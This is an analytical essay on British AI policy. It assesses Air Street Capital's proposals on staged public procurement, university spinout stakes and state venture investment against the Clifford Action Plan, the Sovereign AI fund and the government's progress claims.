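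Isambard-AI is free to use, and people ask for more of anything free, so the fact that it is full is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the Bristol centre, told Olson that charging would exclude some socially valuable projects. In a May 2026 survey, 87% of users said they could not have done their work without free access. Users have an interest in keeping it free, but even a much lower figure would mean the machine had made a good deal of research possible.

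Forecasts of national demand are less reliable. The consultancy Technopolis, also working for the government, estimated that British users need between 33 and 40 billion GPU-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of current demand, which would be around five billion hours. Salmon reported both figures, but they are hard to reconcile, because Isambard-AI, by far the largest of the public AI machines, could supply fewer than 50 million GPU-hours a year even if it never stopped. These totals are a poor basis for deciding how much more compute Britain needs, though it may well need much more.

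Edinburgh still has no supercomputer to replace its old one. Builders had completed the steel frame of the building that will house the new one by September 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). The search for a supplier began only at the end of July 2026, 13 months after Reeves restored the money. EPCC (2026) expects to announce the winner in early 2027 and to open the service in the first quarter of 2028, whereas the Roadmap had promised it for 2027. The cancellation therefore explains only part of the delay. Parsons saw one benefit in the delay, which is that researchers have had time to adapt many of their programs to GPUs.

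They have also lost the machine they were using, ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. It was due to shut on 20 November 2026, according to the ARCHER2 timetable, more than a year before its replacement opens. Parsons called UKRI's decision to close it so early inexplicable. UKRI's *Applying to use high performance computing services* lists smaller national machines open to researchers, including Isambard 3 in Bristol and four new ones planned for 2026. These may be enough for many of the smaller problems Womersley described. For the largest simulations, the gap supports Air Street's complaint that Britain planned its computing badly, even though the government has now promised more money than it earlier cancelled.

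## Whether the state should buy from start-ups or invest in them

Benaich thought British AI was strong by European standards but far behind the leaders. At the Lords hearing, he compared $6 billion for generative AI in San Francisco with $365 million in London. According to his notes on Air Street Press, the San Francisco figure left out OpenAI, so the real gap was wider. He put investment in AI chips between 2019 and 2023 at $7.4 billion in China, $2.9 billion in the United States and $447 million in the whole of Europe.

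The comparison covers only generative AI, so it makes British AI as a whole look poorer than it was. According to UK government figures, British AI companies of all kinds raised £2.6 billion in 2023 alone, and £6 billion in 2025. Investment in American AI companies has soared too, so this growth doesn't mean Britain has caught up.

Benaich blamed changes in government policy, an unwelcoming immigration system and proposed laws that threatened encryption. He didn't think subsidy could replace private investment for long, and he noted that Britain already had plenty of accelerators and support schemes. Air Street wanted the government to become a better customer instead.

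### The "AI Fairy"

The Economist's columnist Duncan Robinson coined the term "Reform Fairy" for the belief that a government can improve public services without spending money or political capital. In a 2023 essay, Air Street Press adapted it to "AI Fairy", for the belief that the latest research can fix decades-old services by some undefined process. The firm expected AI to save the state a lot of money eventually, but argued that the state would first have to pay for new systems, make its data usable and change how it bought technology.

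Its main example was the NHS. People in policy circles often quoted an estimate by the consultancy EY that NHS data was worth £9.6 billion, but the estimate left out the work needed to clean the data. Researchers told Air Street that they spent the first months of any NHS project getting permission to use data and then cleaning it. When DeepMind began working with the NHS in 2015, it found staff relying on pagers and fax machines. It put its AI research aside and built an app to help clinicians manage their tasks.

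Later events support the argument. AI now assists with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, according to the UK government. X-rays suit AI because they are already digital and reading one is a well-defined task. Adoption also had public funding, as the NHS spent £21 million on getting diagnostic tools into 66 hospital trusts.

The firm's example of bad buying was Ajax, an armoured vehicle that General Dynamics was building for the army. An independent review described how the Ministry of Defence's technical bodies feuded and officials ignored warnings from the ground, sometimes wilfully. In his June 2023 panel notes on Air Street Press, Benaich complained that General Dynamics could waste more than £5 billion on Ajax while innovative companies competed for exploratory contracts worth a few million.

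That £5 billion was close to the value of the whole contract, not the amount the army had lost. No start-up could have supplied a fleet of armoured vehicles. Ajax shows that the ministry was a bad customer, but it is little help in judging whether start-ups would have been better suppliers. Air Street, which invests in defence start-ups, answered that cheap drones might replace some failing tank programmes.

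### Contracts in stages

By August 2024 Air Street had a method to propose. Its submission to Clifford on Air Street Press said that a start-up could spend well over a year bidding for a public contract and still get no decision. It might have to pitch to dozens of regional bodies with small budgets. If it won anything, it was often a small grant that led to nothing further. The Ministry of Defence had recently made matters worse by lowering the threshold above which ministers must approve spending from £2 million to £50,000.

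Air Street wanted public bodies to test early versions of products against each other in rounds. A hospital trust that needed software for scheduling operations, for example, might try eight basic versions, keep three for a longer trial and then choose one. After each round, it would give feedback to the remaining companies. It would pay companies according to how far they got, and those eliminated in the first round would get nothing. The winner would get a multi-year contract rather than another pilot or a forced partnership with a larger supplier.

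The contract is the most valuable part for a start-up, because predictable income helps it hire staff and raise money. Paying for participation also reduces the advantage of large companies, which can afford to lose bids. But the trust would pay for several products it would never use, and it would need staff who could compare them. A long contract could also leave the trust with outdated software in a field that changes every few months.

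Start-ups can oversell their products too. In *Code Dependency*, an article in the left-wing journal Renewal, Shearer and Davies (2026) give the example of Babylon Health, which offered online medical appointments and an AI chatbot. Babylon told the NHS that many patients would use the chatbot instead of seeing a GP, and that this would save a lot of money. The savings never came and the company collapsed. A staged trial might have exposed weak technology early, but a trial of a few months can't do much to test a promise about costs over several years.

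Air Street overstated how much public spending start-ups could compete for. It told Clifford that government spending accounted for about 45% of GDP and that start-ups could access this only with "deep pockets, insider networks, and luck". That is about right for total public spending, but most of the money goes on pensions, benefits, public employees' pay and debt interest, which suppliers can't bid for. Public procurement comes to roughly £400 billion a year, or about 15% of GDP. That includes roads, medicines and social care, so the market for AI software is far smaller. It is still large enough to transform a young company, so Air Street could have made its case without the 45% figure.

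### University shares

Benaich had gathered complaints from more than 200 founders through a survey, Spinout.fyi, for his campaign to reduce universities' stakes in spinouts. The founders described secretive negotiations and large university stakes that discouraged investors. Founders with a grievance had the most reason to reply, so the survey is better evidence that these problems existed than of how common they were.

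The government's 2023 review allowed universities to claim up to 10% of a software spinout and 25% of a life sciences one. Air Street proposed 1 to 5% of any spinout. Under its proposal, a university could instead take 1% of the price when the company was sold or listed on a stock market, plus £20,000 for each patent it licensed to the company. For a drug or medical device with clearly identified intellectual property, the university could choose a 1% royalty on sales.

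Suppose a life sciences spinout raises money three times, each time giving new investors 20% of the company, and a larger company then buys it for £100 million. Each round cuts the earlier owners' percentages by a fifth. If all shares sell for the same price, the university gets the following amounts.

| University's terms at the start | Share at the sale | University receives |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the review's limit for life sciences) | 12.8% | £12.8 million |
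| 5% (Air Street's upper limit) | 2.6% | £2.6 million |
| 1% (Air Street's lower limit) | 0.5% | £0.5 million |
| 1% of the sale price | No shares | £1 million, plus patent fees |

A software spinout that gave its university 10% and sold on the same terms would pay the university £5.1 million. The last option in the table is worth twice as much as a 1% stake because new investors don't dilute it.

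The founders and any other original shareholders would own 38% of the life sciences company at the sale if the university had started with 25%, and 49% if it had started with 5%. The difference is worth about £10 million to them, which could easily put someone off founding a company. But it doesn't obviously make the company "essentially uninvestable", which was Air Street's fear. Many investors would accept founders who still owned more than a third after three rounds.

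Air Street wanted its terms to be compulsory, with funding penalties for universities that refused. It had objected to rigid rules for AI, yet it wanted a single standard for companies that depend on their universities to very different degrees. A drug company may depend on one patent and years of laboratory work, while a software company may depend mostly on its founders' skill. The royalty option allows for some of this difference, but a university that chose shares could take no more than 5% of either company.

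### Public money for venture funds

Air Street wanted the British Business Bank to do more than support solo managers like Benaich. It told Clifford that Britain had no funding gap and that the bank should stop claiming there was one. But it still wanted the bank to provide 20% of the money for new managers' funds, within six months of an application.

Air Street also proposed a state follow-on fund. Early investors usually have the right to buy enough shares in later rounds to keep their percentage of the company. A small fund that owns 10% of a company raising £20 million would need £2 million to do this, and might not have it. Under the plan, the state would put up the money if a top American venture firm led the round, and the small fund's manager would receive a share of any profit. Officials would not speak to the company or make their own checks.

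The follow-on fund seems to conflict with the firm's demand that the state make no direct investments after Series A, because it would also cover Series B. Air Street could reply that professional investors would choose the companies. But the taxpayer would bear any loss on the new shares, while the manager would share the profit without having paid for them. The submission also doesn't make clear whether established firms like Air Street could use the scheme.

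The firm had a better case for lighter regulation, which the state could try without risking public money on anyone's fund. It put compliance costs at £100,000 a year for a small British fund, against $30,000 in the United States, and asked for lighter rules that would keep the checks on money laundering.

### What the government took up

In his Action Plan for the UK government, Clifford agreed with Air Street about procurement but not about investment. He wanted the government to become "a great customer" and to pay start-ups for each round of a competition they got through. This is very close to Air Street's proposal, but Clifford cites Cabinet Office guidance on staged competitions, so the idea was already circulating in government. He also wanted contracts to require suppliers to keep adopting newer technology, which would reduce the risk of a long contract leaving the government with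 outdated technology.

The UK government replied to each recommendation in a document published on the same day.

| Air Street's proposal | Clifford's plan | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| Staged trials, with payment by round | Both recommended | Agreed to "scope and understand options", with no mention of payment |
| A multi-year contract for the winner | Central funding to expand successful pilots, but no guaranteed contract | Agreed to look into a service for expanding pilots |
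| No direct state investment after Series A | A new unit that could invest in AI companies, including established ones | Agreed to the unit, but left direct investment off its list of activities |
| University stakes of 1 to 5% | No proposal | No commitment |
| Support for new and solo fund managers | No proposal | No commitment |

In the newsletter published on Air Street Press on 2 February 2025, Benaich and Chalmers commended the plan for its ambition but called it "top-level", and thought everything would depend on how the government carried it out. Britain had never lacked units for thinking about technology, they wrote, but these had usually declined because nobody at the top was interested. They described the proposed investment unit, UK Sovereign AI, as a "government-backed lab" but didn't mention its power to buy shares, the recommendation that conflicted most with their own advice.

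### The state as a shareholder

Air Street had told Clifford that the government was a poor direct investor. It argued that an advanced technology company that needed the state as a shareholder by Series B had probably failed to find enough customers. In Air Street's view, the state should let such a company fail or be bought, because keeping it alive would tie up talent and capital. Air Street made an exception for very young companies with a clear link to national security.

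Clifford thought this kind of caution would leave Britain dependent on foreign AI. He argued that the leading companies were so far ahead that private investors could not be expected to fund a new challenger alone, at least for two or three years. He wanted Britain to have "national champions" in the most important areas of AI, modelled on the work of the state agencies that directed industrial development in Japan and Singapore in the 1960s. Besides money, the state could offer a company computing power, data and help with recruiting from abroad. In return, the public would get a share of the profits and some influence over the technology.

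Private investors have little reason to count national security among their returns, so they may invest less in a strategic company than would be best for the country. This is the best reason for the state to invest, but it is weaker when private investors are willing to fill the funding round themselves.

The government's list in January 2025 did not include direct investment, but Sovereign AI launched in April 2026 as a venture fund of up to £500 million. According to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding*, ministers argued that too many British companies were failing to turn research into large businesses. The fund's chair, James Wise, has remained a partner at the venture firm Balderton, so a private investor with his own portfolio helps direct public money.

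Wise rejected the idea that a state fund would be slow. At the launch he described meeting a company's founders on Monday, doing due diligence on Tuesday, deciding on Wednesday and celebrating on Thursday, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). This answers one common complaint about government, but a single day of due diligence would do little to reassure anyone who doubts that the state can pick good companies.

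The fund invests at every stage from the earliest to "growth", according to the UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups*. In November 2026 it joined a Series C round, two stages beyond Air Street's limit, for Fractile, a British designer of AI chips. The round raised more than £500 million and valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The private investors included CapitalG and Lightspeed.

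With backers like these, Fractile doesn't fit Air Street's description of a failing company that only the state will support. But it is unclear what the state's money added. The fund normally invests £1 million to £10 million at a time, and £10 million would have been less than 2% of the round and bought less than 0.2% of the company. A holding that small might make a profit, but it would give ministers almost no say over where Fractile builds its chips or who buys the company.

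Air Street might have found it easier to accept the fund's investment in Agon, a British maker of autonomous defence systems. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026) announced the deal twelve days after Fractile's. The investment has the link to national security that Air Street asked for, although Air Street would have allowed it only at an early stage.

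Shearer and Davies criticised Clifford's plan from the opposite position. They thought it was "either blind or resigned" to the power of the few large technology companies that control the computing infrastructure AI depends on. They argued that a British champion might behave like an American one, or be bought by one, as Google bought DeepMind. They feared that the state would subsidise companies without getting enough in return, and suggested that anyone using public infrastructure should have to give up an ownership stake, share data or publish their models.

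Air Street Press criticised Sovereign AI when it was still a proposal, and the fund has since met part of the objection by taking shares. But a small stake can't prevent a foreign takeover, and it doesn't reduce the concentration of computing power. Air Street's alternative, buying from start-ups, has the same weakness. A start-up that wins an NHS contract may run its product on an American company's model and cloud service, in which case some of the public money goes to the incumbents.

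The government has also begun to use Sovereign AI to buy from AI companies. On 31 August 2026 it opened the first competitions in a £100 million procurement scheme, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). The four competitions cover NHS productivity, efficient computing, defence systems and the security of AI agents. Companies can receive some of the money upfront and will keep the intellectual property they create.

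This is the closest the government has come to Air Street's idea of supporting start-ups by buying from them. It is also tiny, at about 0.025% of a year's public procurement. Air Street complained that start-ups won pilots and then got no further, so the scheme will fix that problem only if the winners go on to get large contracts.

### The count of 38 out of 50

In January 2026 the UK government announced that it had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions" in Clifford's plan. It didn't define "met" in its progress report. For several recommendations on procurement, the government had committed only to exploring options, which it could do by writing a paper, without changing how any hospital buys software.

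The government counted five designated AI Growth Zones as progress, but in the same report listed "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among the work still to do. The trade body techUK, which welcomed the report, found in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) that most of the notable progress was in planning and setting up new institutions. Work on spreading successful pilots across the country was still under way. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calculated that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

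Li was harsher in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, writing that if activity were the measure of success, "Britain would be leading the world". This is a little unfair to the X-ray programme, which has reached many patients, but it is a reasonable criticism of the headline number.

On procurement, the government reported that it had developed tenders meant to get regional AI products built within six months, and had created a single point of contact for companies that want to sell AI to the state. The contact point is a step towards what Air Street wanted in 2023, when it complained that a health start-up had no central way to sell to the NHS. But the progress report doesn't show what share of public contracts went to start-ups or whether that share had grown, and Clifford's plan had set no target for it. When the Treasury opened its competitions seven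 months later, it still said that smaller companies were too often "locked out of public contracts".
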